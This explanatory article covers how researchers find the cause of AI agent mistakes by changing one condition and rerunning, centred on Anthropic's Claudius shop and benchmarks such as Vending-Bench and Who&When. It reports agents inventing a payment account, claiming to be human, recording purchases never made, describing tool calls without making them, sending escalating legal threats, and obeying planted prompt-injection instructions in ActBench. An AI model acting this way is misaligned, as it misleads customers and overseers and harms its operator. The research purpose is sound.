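# Finding the cause of an AI agent's mistake by changing one thing and running it again

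## The mistake to be explained and its four candidate causes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In each round, the model reads a text describing its situation and writes a reply. A program turns parts of that reply into actions, such as sending an email, placing an order or changing a price, and gives the model the outcome as more text in the next round. Agents sometimes make blunders. A blunder is an action that fails the agent's assigned goal and that a competent person in its place would have avoided, such as selling goods for less than they cost when the goal is to make a profit.

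The record of an agent's mistake shows what the agent did, but often not why. The four candidate causes are that the agent lacked a fact, lost track of a fact it once had, was inclined by its training to please people, or reasoned badly. To tell these apart, a researcher can change one part of the agent's set-up (an intervention) and run the agent again to see whether the mistake still occurs.

### The shop and its keeper

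In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates the safety of AI systems, on the project. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

The trade itself is easy. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Autonomous Organizations*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said any adult could run the simulated vending business on which his firm had earlier tested models. He thought even a fixed algorithm that tracked sales and reordered what sold could do a decent job.

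The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general-purpose assistant that nobody had trained for shopkeeping. Everything built around a model is called its scaffold. The first part of the shop's scaffold was the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. The prompt gave Claudius the persona of a vending machine owner and the goal of making profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It included a warning that the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, the capacities of the machine and the storeroom, and a note that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published contains no product costs and no rule about margins.

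Claudius could act through several tools:

- a web search for researching products;
- an email tool for reaching wholesalers and asking for physical help, although the messages went no further than Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent;
- Slack, the office messaging system, where customers made requests and complaints;
- control over the prices at the checkout.

The remaining part is memory. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The shop's full history, the record of earlier steps that the agent sees when choosing its next one, would have been too long for it. So Claudius also had a memory tool, a set of notes where it could store information such as current balances and projected cash flow and read it later. Information that had dropped out of the window could affect Claudius's next decision only if Claudius had written it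 down and read it back.

In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund's co-founder Lukas Petersson said they put all this together in about three days. Backlund recalled that they used almost the same code as in their simulation and replaced the simulated parts with real ones. The builders expected the agent to study sales figures and choose snacks. They had not designed it to take orders, but customers placed orders over Slack anyway, and most of the trouble came through that channel.

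### What went wrong

Claudius did some things well. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for special items, it set up a service for them. It also refused orders for sensitive items and attempts to get harmful instructions from it.

Then an employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees joined in, and Claudius began selling metal cubes. It quoted prices for them without doing any research, and Anthropic reported that it priced potentially high-margin items below cost. Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME that Claudius ordered around 40 of the cubes and sold most of them at a loss. The shop's net worth fell over the month from $1,000 to just under $800, and Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to the purchase of metal cubes.

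Claudius also steadily lost money on discounts. Customers talked it into providing numerous discount codes over Slack, and it let others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

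For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had invented. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring staff fridge. It raised only one price because of high demand during the whole month, increasing the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

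### Four explanations of one sale

Why would an agent with instructions to make a profit sell tungsten below cost?

Claudius may not have known the cost. A missing fact is information that the agent needed but did not have in its input or know from training. The price of a novelty metal cube is a good candidate, since the published instructions did not include it and the training data may well have lacked a reliable current figure. Claudius also quoted prices without researching them, which fits this explanation. But it did at some point buy the cubes, and the cost presumably appeared in its input with the order. If it had already promised a low price by then, not knowing the cost would explain the promise but not the purchase.

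Alternatively, the cost may have been a lost fact, one that the agent once had but no longer has in its context when it acts. Claudius could have seen the price when it bought the cubes, then answered a customer some days later, when the order was no longer in its context window and no note had restored it. A later change to the shop makes this plausible. Anthropic's December 2025 sequel, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that Claudius could "now always see" what it had paid for its stock, which implies that the first version could not. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar problem with later models on the firm's other vending machines. Agents gave customers false information about their orders when the correct information no longer fitted in the context window, or when they failed to check with a tool.

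The third candidate is a disposition, which is a trained tendency, such as agreeing to requests, that shapes an agent's choices even when the facts are available. Developers train assistants like Claude to be helpful to the person they are talking to, and in a shop that person is the customer, who wants a cube at a low price. Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's team on the project, told TIME that Claudius often complied in direct response to appeals to fairness, as when one employee complained that a colleague had a discount code and he had none. If a disposition caused the mistake, Claudius would have sold the cube too cheaply even with its cost in plain view.

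Weak reasoning could cause the mistake even if the agent has the figures and no particular inclination to favour the customer. The agent may fail to compare the price with the cost before it commits itself, or fail to foresee that forty small losses will add up.

Each of the four causes could explain the sale, and they can also combine. Claudius had a search tool and could have looked up the cost of a cube. If it didn't know the cost, its failure to look still needs explaining. It may have hurried to satisfy the customer (a disposition), or it may not have seen that it needed the cost to quote a price (weak reasoning). In either case, the missing fact would have contributed to the mistake but would itself have an earlier cause.

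Claudius's other mistakes narrow the candidates a little. Eagerness to please is a poor explanation for the Irn-Bru, because the most pleasing answer to a customer offering $100 was yes. The Coke Zero case is evidence against a missing fact, since the customer had just supplied it, and against eagerness to please, since Claudius did not do as the customer suggested. The discount codes came back after an employee had stated the relevant fact and Claudius had acted on it, so a missing fact was not the cause. Claudius may instead have forgotten its decision, given in to new requests, or failed to think the policy through. A missing or lost account name would explain why Claudius could not give the correct payment account, but not why it invented one. It would be surprising if a single cause explained all the mistakes.

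More detail does not always settle such a case. Andon Labs published parts of the conversations from a "happy hour" at which one of its later agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold everything for $1. A customer offered $1,000 for a thousand credits worth $50 each. After being corrected, the agent calculated their value as $50,000 and praised the deal as an incredible investment. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Every figure it needed was in the conversation, so neither a missing fact nor a lost one explains the mistake. Andon Labs did not choose between the other two causes. It took the episode as a sign both of chatbot training that puts customers ahead of profit and of a serious lack of general reasoning and intuition. When somebody asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent compared about $493,000 in costs with $40 in revenue and asked for guidance.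 It could therefore do the sum, but the transcript cannot show whether it failed to do so earlier because it reasoned poorly or because it was not inclined to.

### Anthropic's own diagnosis

Anthropic proposed its own causes, which overlap with most of these. It wrote that many of the mistakes were "very likely" the result of too little scaffolding, meaning that the model needed more careful prompts and easier business tools. Better search would probably help, as would customer-management software to track interactions, because learning and memory had been substantial challenges. Anthropic also "speculated" that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius far too willing to agree immediately to requests such as those for discounts. It expected general improvements in model intelligence and long-context handling to remove some of the failures too. In the longer term, it suggested training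 models specifically for business by rewarding sound decisions.

In its December report, Anthropic weighed the same causes differently. It called the first-phase model "very intelligent" and said its struggles were "likely" due to the lack of proper tools. Near the end, it said it suspected that training the model to be helpful had caused many of the problems across both phases. Petersson's recollection in Latent Space supports the model's disposition as the cause. He said the builders had wanted an entrepreneur who would stock an odd item only if, say, five other people also asked for it, but they got an assistant that fetched whatever anyone requested.

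These are informed guesses, honestly hedged, by people who watched the shop every day. But Anthropic reported no comparison run for the first phase, such as a second Claudius serving the same customers with the cost of each item on display, or one with the same information but a sterner persona. The incidents also weren't independent. Customers told their colleagues what worked, so forty bad sales are much weaker evidence than forty separate trials would be. Anthropic offered no guess about the cause of one two-day episode, in which Claudius claimed to be human and promised to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer and a red tie. The company wrote that it did not understand what had triggered this.

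### What hangs on the answer

Each cause needs a different repair. If the agent never had the cost price, the shop's operator can add a cost column to the inventory system in an afternoon. If the agent had the price but lost it, it needs better notes or a longer context window. If the cause is a disposition, new instructions may suppress it, but the tendency comes from training, so correcting it is up to the model's developer. If the cause is weak reasoning, the operator can do little except add checks and wait for a better model.

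The four causes are also likely to change differently over time. Errors of reasoning should become less common as models improve. Missing facts will keep causing mistakes wherever an operator forgets to supply them, unless the agent learns to look for them. Agents should lose facts more often as assignments grow longer and customers more numerous. A disposition may not fade as models improve, and it can reverse. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the later Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulated shop, avoided refunds and coordinated prices. The cause also affects the scale of the damage. Anthropic worried about an economy in which many agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. That danger is much greater if the fault lies in the model than if it lies in a single shop's paperwork.

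The shop has done better since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as saying that he does not think humans could do much better at the job now. He sells the technology, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but Anthropic's own figures also show a recovery in the second phase. The company changed the model, the tools and the instructions along the way, so we cannot tell from the recovery which of them had been at fault. Agents still make other errors. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had a newer agent, Vendo, take orders from roughly 25 journalists at Fortune. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made, then bought everything in a rush the night before the event.

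## What changing one thing and running again can show

People usually explain an agent's mistake by reading the transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did, and naming the cause that seems to fit. Anthropic diagnosed Claudius in much this way. The reader can also be a second language model, which researchers call a judge. Reading takes few resources and requires only the transcript, not a working copy of the agent and its surroundings. It is harder than it sounds, though, because an agent can carry on after a mistake, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

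### Naming a cause from the transcript

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They built Who&When, a benchmark (a standard test set) of failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, human annotators marked the agent and step behind the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Judges named the right agent in at best 53.5% of cases and the right step in at best 14.2%, and their accuracy fell as the logs grew longer. The annotators were unsure about some failures and disagreed about others, so the answer key is also partly a matter of judgement.

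Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step 43% to 52% of the time on short logs, which average nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on long logs, which average 29. The models named the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases. The differences between the five models mean little because the test sets were probably small. All the scores are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests sets of only 63 and 28 logs.

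Transcripts may contain more information than judges' answers show. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 14% at best. But the classifiers, unlike the models, had been trained on labeled logs from the same benchmark.

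Who&When tests whether a method can identify which agent went wrong and when. The shop had only one agent, and anyone with the log can find the message in which it quoted a price below cost. Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not settle why the agent quoted that price.

Other researchers have tried to classify failures by kind. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 kinds, under the name MAST. When three annotators first applied the list to five transcripts, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised the definitions until it reached 0.88. That is a good score, but it shows only that different readers use the labels in the same way. They could all agree that an agent failed to check its work and still be wrong that this made the run fail.

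Several of MAST's labels describe verification failures, in which a system checks its work badly or not at all. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that, in MAST's own results, these failures are also common in successful runs. A missing check in a failed run is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Similarly, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research. If it also skipped the research before its profitable sales, the omission does much less to explain the unprofitable ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that a label assigned from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

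Some failures cannot be diagnosed from their logs. For *PrefixGuard* (2026), AI reviewers examined 500 failed runs from four benchmarks and could not assess 147 of them. Some of the problems they labelled in the other runs were ones the agent later recovered from.

### A share that explains nothing

Counting labels over thousands of runs does not remove the difficulty. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reanalysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs for studying agent safety. In the attack runs, the benchmark's designers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. They found that of the 9,199 successful attacks, in which the agent obeyed those instructions, 84.9% came through service responses, the data an outside service returns when the agent calls it.

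Service responses were the channel for 84.9% of successful attacks, mostly because the designers had used that channel in 225 of the 266 tasks that could be classified, or 84.6%. The share therefore doesn't show that agents trust outside services too much. Attacks through service responses succeeded in 7,810 of 13,500 runs (58%), and attacks through local material, such as files and stored memories, succeeded in 1,389 of 2,460 (56%). After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15 (a value of 1 means no difference), with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

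A different way of counting reverses the order. Among runs where the researchers could locate the agent's first contact with the malicious text, attacks succeeded 58% of the time through services and 66% of the time through local material. But they could locate that contact in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, so the two groups are not comparable. The tasks also differed. On versions with no attack, agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the local ones. Each of these differences is a confound, another difference between the conditions that could explain the results. The researchers drew no conclusion in either direction.

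The shop's record has the same weakness. Most of Claudius's trouble came through Slack, but Slack was also where customers placed their orders.

Judges can improve when they can run simple experiments, such as a test to check a suspicion, instead of only reading. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best judge could run code and tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while it investigated why software agents had failed. Its kappa was 0.833, close to the 0.929 that human annotators reached. Not every model gained from the sandbox, and the weaker judges blamed defects in the task too often.

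### The effect of a change

In an experiment, the researcher decides which runs receive the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. An ablation is an experiment that removes, adds or swaps one component of a system and compares the results with the unchanged system. Each condition in the comparison is an arm. The causal effect of an intervention is then a subtraction:

**effect = failure rate without the intervention − failure rate with it**

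Suppose a copy of Claudius sells a tungsten cube too cheaply in 60 of 100 runs when its input omits the cube's cost, and in 20 of 100 when its input includes it. Supplying the cost reduces the rate of the mistake by 40 percentage points, so its effect is 40 points. A negative effect would mean that the intervention made the mistake more common.

In the ChainSWE benchmark, whose results Pakhomov and Nijkamp report, coding agents repair several bugs in the same software one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier ones had been repaired correctly, and 36.5% when they had to build on the software as earlier attempts had left it. Starting from correct repairs therefore raised the success rate by 22.4 points. The agents still failed on 41.1% of the bugs with that clean start, so damage from earlier attempts cannot explain all the failures.

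The same change may have a forty-point effect for one model and group of customers and a ten-point effect for another. The effect also depends on when the researcher makes the change. Telling Claudius the cost before a customer asks for a cube tests whether it will offer a bad price, while telling it after it has promised a bad price tests whether it will break a promise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the general point that editing what an agent sees, without undoing what the mistake changed in the world, measures only the direct effect of the information. To measure the total effect, the researcher has to go back to a point before the mistake.

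The new run can start from the beginning or from a restored point in the old run. Restoring a point, which a later section covers, is not always possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 recorded runs could be replayed exactly.

### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and mere repairs

A cause is necessary for a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. It is sufficient if it is enough to bring about the failure when everything else is in place. A researcher tests whether the missing cost was necessary by supplying the cost in a run that failed, and whether it was sufficient by removing the cost from a run that went well.

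Who&When defines a decisive error as one that was necessary for the failure, meaning that correcting it would have saved the run. Annotators and judges applied this definition by reading the runs. Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), tests by experiment whether an error is sufficient to cause failure. Liu, Xi and colleagues replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the outcome changed from success to failure. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which the inserted error was the known cause.

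However, an error that a researcher inserts may not resemble one that an agent would make. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that give away the answer. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that reads one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but worse on natural failures, so the two tied overall. Inserting an error can therefore show that it is enough to ruin a run, but not how often agents make that error on their own.

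Because agents behave partly at random, necessity and sufficiency usually come in degrees. In the invented figures used earlier, 60 of 100 runs fail without the cost and 20 of 100 fail with it. If showing Claudius the cost never causes a bad sale that would not otherwise have happened, then 40 of the 60 failures depended on the missing cost, so its absence was necessary in two thirds of them. Of the 80 runs that go well with the cost, 40 would have failed without it, so its absence is sufficient in half of those. Both fractions come from the same 40-point difference, but an operator investigating last week's losses needs the first, while one deciding whether it is safe to delete the cost column needs the second.

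A change can have no effect even when it removes a real cause of the mistake. If Claudius has not been given an item's cost and is also so eager to please that it would sell at a loss anyway, supplying the cost alone changes nothing. Neither does a sterner persona alone, because either cause is enough to produce the mistake. Only changing both will reveal this, and a later section covers combined changes. A change can also have no effect because it was too weak, for example if the cost was on line 400 of a long price list.

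A successful repair doesn't always point to the cause either. Suppose the operator programs the checkout to reject any price below cost. That would stop below-cost sales whether the cause was a missing fact, a lost fact, a disposition or weak reasoning. Subtler repairs have the same problem. Showing a cost figure beside each order supplies information, but it also reminds an agent that already had the information to think about costs. A stronger model may avoid the mistake by searching for a price that the weaker model never looked up, so that better reasoning makes up for a missing fact. MAST reports gains of 9.4% and 15.6% from two changes to the design of agent systems. Those gains are good evidence that the changes helped, but much weaker evidence that the failures on MAST's list had been holding the systems back.

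### What each cause predicts for the below-cost sale

One repair can fit several causes, but the causes differ in their predictions across a set of interventions. Consider the moment when a customer asks Claudius for a tungsten cube. A researcher could make any of these changes:

- put the purchase price of the cube next to the customer's request;
- restore everything Claudius has already seen, such as an old invoice, but add nothing new;
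- replace the obliging shopkeeper in the system prompt with a hard-nosed merchant, without giving any figures or new procedures;
- put a stronger model in the same shop, with the same prompt, tools and notes.

The table gives the expected result if a single cause is responsible.

| If the cause is... | Supply the cost | Restore earlier records | Change the persona | Use a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
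| a missing fact | Below-cost sales stop | No change, because no record contains the cost | Little change, though higher prices may avoid some losses by luck | Little change, unless the model knows the cost or looks it up |
| a lost fact | Below-cost sales stop | Below-cost sales stop | Little change | Fewer, if the model keeps and rereads better notes |
| a disposition to please | They continue with the cost in plain view | They continue | They stop or become rarer | Either direction, depending on how the developer trained the new model |
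| weak reasoning | Most continue, though the figure may prompt a comparison | Most continue | Most continue | They stop or become rarer |

Giving the agent the cost can't show whether it never had that fact or had it and lost it, because the change fixes the mistake in both cases. Restoring old records can, because it returns only what the agent once had. If neither change helps, the remaining possible causes are the agent's disposition and its reasoning. Changing the persona is the best way to tell these apart, but it is imperfect because describing a hard-nosed merchant may also prompt a weak reasoner to think about margins.

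The researcher can stop a copy of the run just before the sale and ask the agent what profit the sale would bring. If the agent calculates the loss correctly, but other copies still make the sale, inability to do the sum is a poor explanation for the mistake. The agent at Andon Labs' happy hour did such a sum when asked, but only after it had made the sales.

Switching to the stronger model is the hardest change to interpret because it alters all four suspected causes at once. The new model may know the price of tungsten from training, take better notes, treat customers differently and reason better.

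Pakhomov and Nijkamp drew up a similar table for a related problem, the tendency of agents to get worse late in a long run. The possible causes they consider are the agent's own earlier errors, its belief about who wrote the earlier text, and simply the length of that text. Each cause predicts a different pattern and needs a different fix. Pakhomov and Nijkamp treat the whole set of comparisons as the result and warn against relying on any one of them.

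### Controls

The most basic control is to rerun the unchanged agent too, because a run chosen for its failure may succeed the second time by chance. If Claudius makes the mistake 60% of the time, 40% of reruns will go well with nothing changed. If a researcher tries five useless changes on a failed run, once each, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one will appear to fix the mistake.

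Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, may not make runs repeatable. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model on an outside company's servers, none of the four answers they could compare came back the same. The researcher therefore needs to run the agent many times with the change and many times without it, and should decide in advance what will count as a failure.

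Another control adds irrelevant text of the same length as the real addition, like a placebo in a drug trial. Adding the cost of a cube also makes the input longer, and extra text can change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains, for instance by pushing older messages out of the context window. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose matching both the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and the number of turns in the conversation. If the failure rate is 60% with no addition, 50% with irrelevant text and 20% with the cost, then adding any text at all lowers it by 10 points and the cost itself lowers it by another 30.

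Using the cube's dimensions as the irrelevant text would control for length, while using another product's cost would also control for the hint that costs are worth thinking about. If the other product's cost stops the bad sales, Claudius had probably needed a reminder to think about costs more than it needed the cube's cost.

The new text should also appear to come from the same source in every arm. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and attributed them, word for word, to a user, a tool or a memory. Models then openly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. If one arm gets the cost from a supplier's email and another gets filler in the system prompt, the comparison mixes the effect of the fact with the effect of its source.

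The reverse test removes the fact from a run that went well. If Claudius prices cubes correctly when it can see the cost and starts to sell them at a loss once the cost is gone, it was relying on that figure in the good runs. If nothing changes, Claudius was getting the price some other way, or was charging enough out of habit. The cost may survive in a note, an old email or the agent's own earlier reasoning, and the researcher has to remove it from all of them for the test to work. The researcher also needs to rerun the good runs unchanged, because with a failure rate of 20%, about one in five will go badly the next time by chance.

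### How many runs

Small experiments produce large differences by accident. Say that Claudius makes the mistake in 3 of 5 runs without the cost and in 1 of 5 with it. The failure rates are 60% and 20%, so the estimated effect is 40 points, which sounds decisive. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 5) ≈ 0.28, or 28 points.

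A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −15 to +95 points. The result fits both a fix that almost always works and one that does some harm. The formula is unreliable for so few runs, but an exact calculation also leaves chance as a plausible explanation. If the cost made no difference and four of the ten runs were going to fail anyway, at least three of those four would fall in the arm without the cost about 26% of the time.

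If the failure rates stayed the same over 100 runs per arm, the standard error would fall to about 6 points and the interval would narrow to between 28 and 52 points. That would leave little doubt that supplying the cost helps, although the highest estimate of the benefit would still be almost twice the lowest.

Smaller effects need far more runs, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. Pakhomov and Nijkamp plan their experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the target size. By their formula, 100 independent runs per arm are enough to detect an effect of about 20 percentage points, but 5 points requires about 1,500.

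Independent runs are hard to get because repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other. The pair have designed, but not yet run, an experiment with three repeats from each of 288 starting points, or 864 runs per arm. They count these as only 400 to 550 independent runs, enough to detect an effect of 8 to 10 points. Similarly, a hundred reruns of one customer's request for a cube would show how Claudius responds to that request, but a researcher would also have to vary the products and customers to learn how it sets prices in general.

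## Supplying the missing fact

The most direct test for a missing fact is to supply it before the agent decides, change nothing else, and see whether the mistake still occurs. If the mistake disappears, one thing remains open. The agent may have had no way to get the fact, or it may have had a way and not taken it, as when Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without using its search tool. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can add a third arm that withholds the fact but lets the agent obtain it, for example by asking a person. Each kind of failure then produces its own pattern:

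| | Fact withheld, no way to get it | Fact supplied | Fact withheld, but available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact was absent | Fails | Succeeds | Asks and succeeds |
| The agent could have got the fact but never sought it | Fails | Succeeds | Fails without asking |
| The agent does not use the fact even when it has it | Fails | Fails | Fails whether or not it asks |

### Corrections in the shop and the café

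People who work alongside agents run a rough version of this test whenever they correct one. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius's manager was Seymour Cash, an agent that ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic reports that an engineer asked the shop for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price had risen or receive it if the price had fallen. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

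The plan ended as soon as the employee told the agents about the Act. We would expect this if they hadn't known the law, but also if they had known it and hadn't thought of it. The Act is a popular piece of trivia, so it was probably in the model's training data. To check, a researcher could ask a fresh copy of the model, outside the shop, whether American law allows futures contracts in onions. If it answered correctly, the agents had known the law and the employee had reminded them of it.

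By bringing up a law while the agents were arranging a deal, the employee also signaled disapproval, and Seymour Cash's apology suggests that it took the message as a reprimand. An agent that is too eager to please might drop a plan just to avoid disapproval. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give some copies of the agents the law in a neutral list of rules, before anybody mentions onions, and give other copies an objection with no reason attached. If the bare objection stopped the contract as often as the law did, the incident would be weak evidence that a missing fact caused the mistake. The contract was also a bet on the price of onions, which is odd for a snack shop, and the agents could cancel it on legal grounds without noticing that problem.

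Another correction in the shop contained two facts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed off and replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway. Either fact might have been enough to change its mind, and it is unclear from the reply whether Claudius already knew that the hire needed approval.

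Andon Labs has since put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the firm's account of the first week of inventory, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and dropped the idea only when they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

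Mona's first response makes disapproval a less likely explanation here than in the onion case. An agent that wanted only to appease the staff could have apologised and cancelled the eggs. Mona looked for another way to cook, so it seems to have used the content of the correction, though offering a workaround can also please people. The two facts also differ in kind. Training could not have told Mona what equipment this particular café has, so if nobody had given it an equipment list, the stove is a good example of an absent fact, although Mona could have asked. The danger of exploding eggs is closer to common knowledge, and Mona may have known it and failed to apply it.

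Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast. A missing fact is a poor explanation for that order, since a language model's training almost certainly covers the difference between canned and fresh tomatoes.

### A false belief about deliveries

A better candidate for a proper test had appeared before the shop opened, in the simulation that Andon Labs based the shop on. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business that an agent runs with a starting balance of $500 and a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders from them by email. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real product information from the web. A second agent handles tasks that would be physical in the real world, such as filling the machine and collecting the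 cash, on the first agent's instructions. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, the variety of goods, the weekday, the season and the weather.

Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold and whether any email has come. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times. Every model had runs that collapsed, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned the most on average.

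The collapses usually began in the same way. When the agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. It told its helper to fill the machine, the helper reported that the goods were not in storage, and the agent concluded that something had gone badly wrong. It could have recovered by checking the storage again in the afternoon or waiting for the email that announced the delivery.

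The models did neither in these runs. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storage once, before the goods came, accused the supplier of keeping its money, and sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After a similar start, OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls without making them.

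The agents may have failed because nobody had told them how deliveries work. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance, the daily fee and the amount of history the agent could see (covered in the next section), but they report no test in which they told the agent the delivery rule. They could have done so with one sentence in the system prompt, saying that goods can arrive at any hour of the delivery date and that an email confirms when they are in storage.

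That sentence would probably prevent many of the collapses, but it would correct only the agents' false belief, not their failure to recover from it. A person who had made the same assumption would have recovered within a day. An agent that knows the delivery rule may still collapse the next time something unexpected happens, such as a supplier going out of business. Fewer collapses in the runs with the rule would therefore identify the usual trigger, but wouldn't show that the agent can handle surprises.

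The agents could also have worked out the rule. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up on the business and spent hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. It then reread an old email from the supplier, noticed that it was sent after the failed attempt to fill the machine, and went back to selling. In the table's terms, the delivery rule looks like a fact that the agents could have got but did not seek.

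A full run takes five to ten hours, and five runs per arm would leave wide uncertainty, as the earlier arithmetic shows. A researcher could save most of the running time by starting every run on the evening before a delivery.

### Supplying the whole plan

Controlled experiments exist for other kinds of work. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, tested agents that help customers of a phone company. A language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone, so the agent often has to talk the customer through a step such as turning off airplane mode. On 114 such tasks, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time and its o4-mini 42%.

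In one arm, Barres and colleagues gave the agent an oracle plan, the exact sequence of tool calls that would solve the problem, including those the customer had to make. Both models did better, and o4-mini gained more. But such a plan supplies much more than a missing fact. It includes the result of the diagnosis, so the agent doesn't have to find information or reason from it. In the shop, the equivalent would be telling Claudius what to charge for a cube. The improvement shows that working out what to do was part of the difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the agents lacked information or drew the wrong conclusions from it.

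Another arm removed the customer. The agent received a ticket that summarised the problem and the conditions for success, and it controlled the phone itself. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher than in the normal arm for gpt-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of communicating with and guiding a user. The arm doesn't isolate the effect of supplying facts, because the agent also no longer has to draw them out of a customer, explain the steps, or wait for someone else to carry them out correctly. Removing the customer also removes the simulated customer's mistakes, which made the task impossible in 3 of the 50 conversations that human annotators checked.

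The agents had trouble with long tasks even without a customer. Removing the customer raised their scores by 30 to 40 points on the shorter tasks, but by less than 20 on the tasks that needed the most actions.

Barres and colleagues also wrote a version of the company's policy with detailed workflows for each type of problem. It slightly improved results in the normal arm and in the arm without a customer, but it made both models worse when they already had the oracle plan. The researchers suspect that the two sets of instructions confused the agents. So if a supplied fact doesn't help, it may be irrelevant to the mistake, or the added text may have done harm that cancelled the fact's benefit.

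### Letting the agent ask

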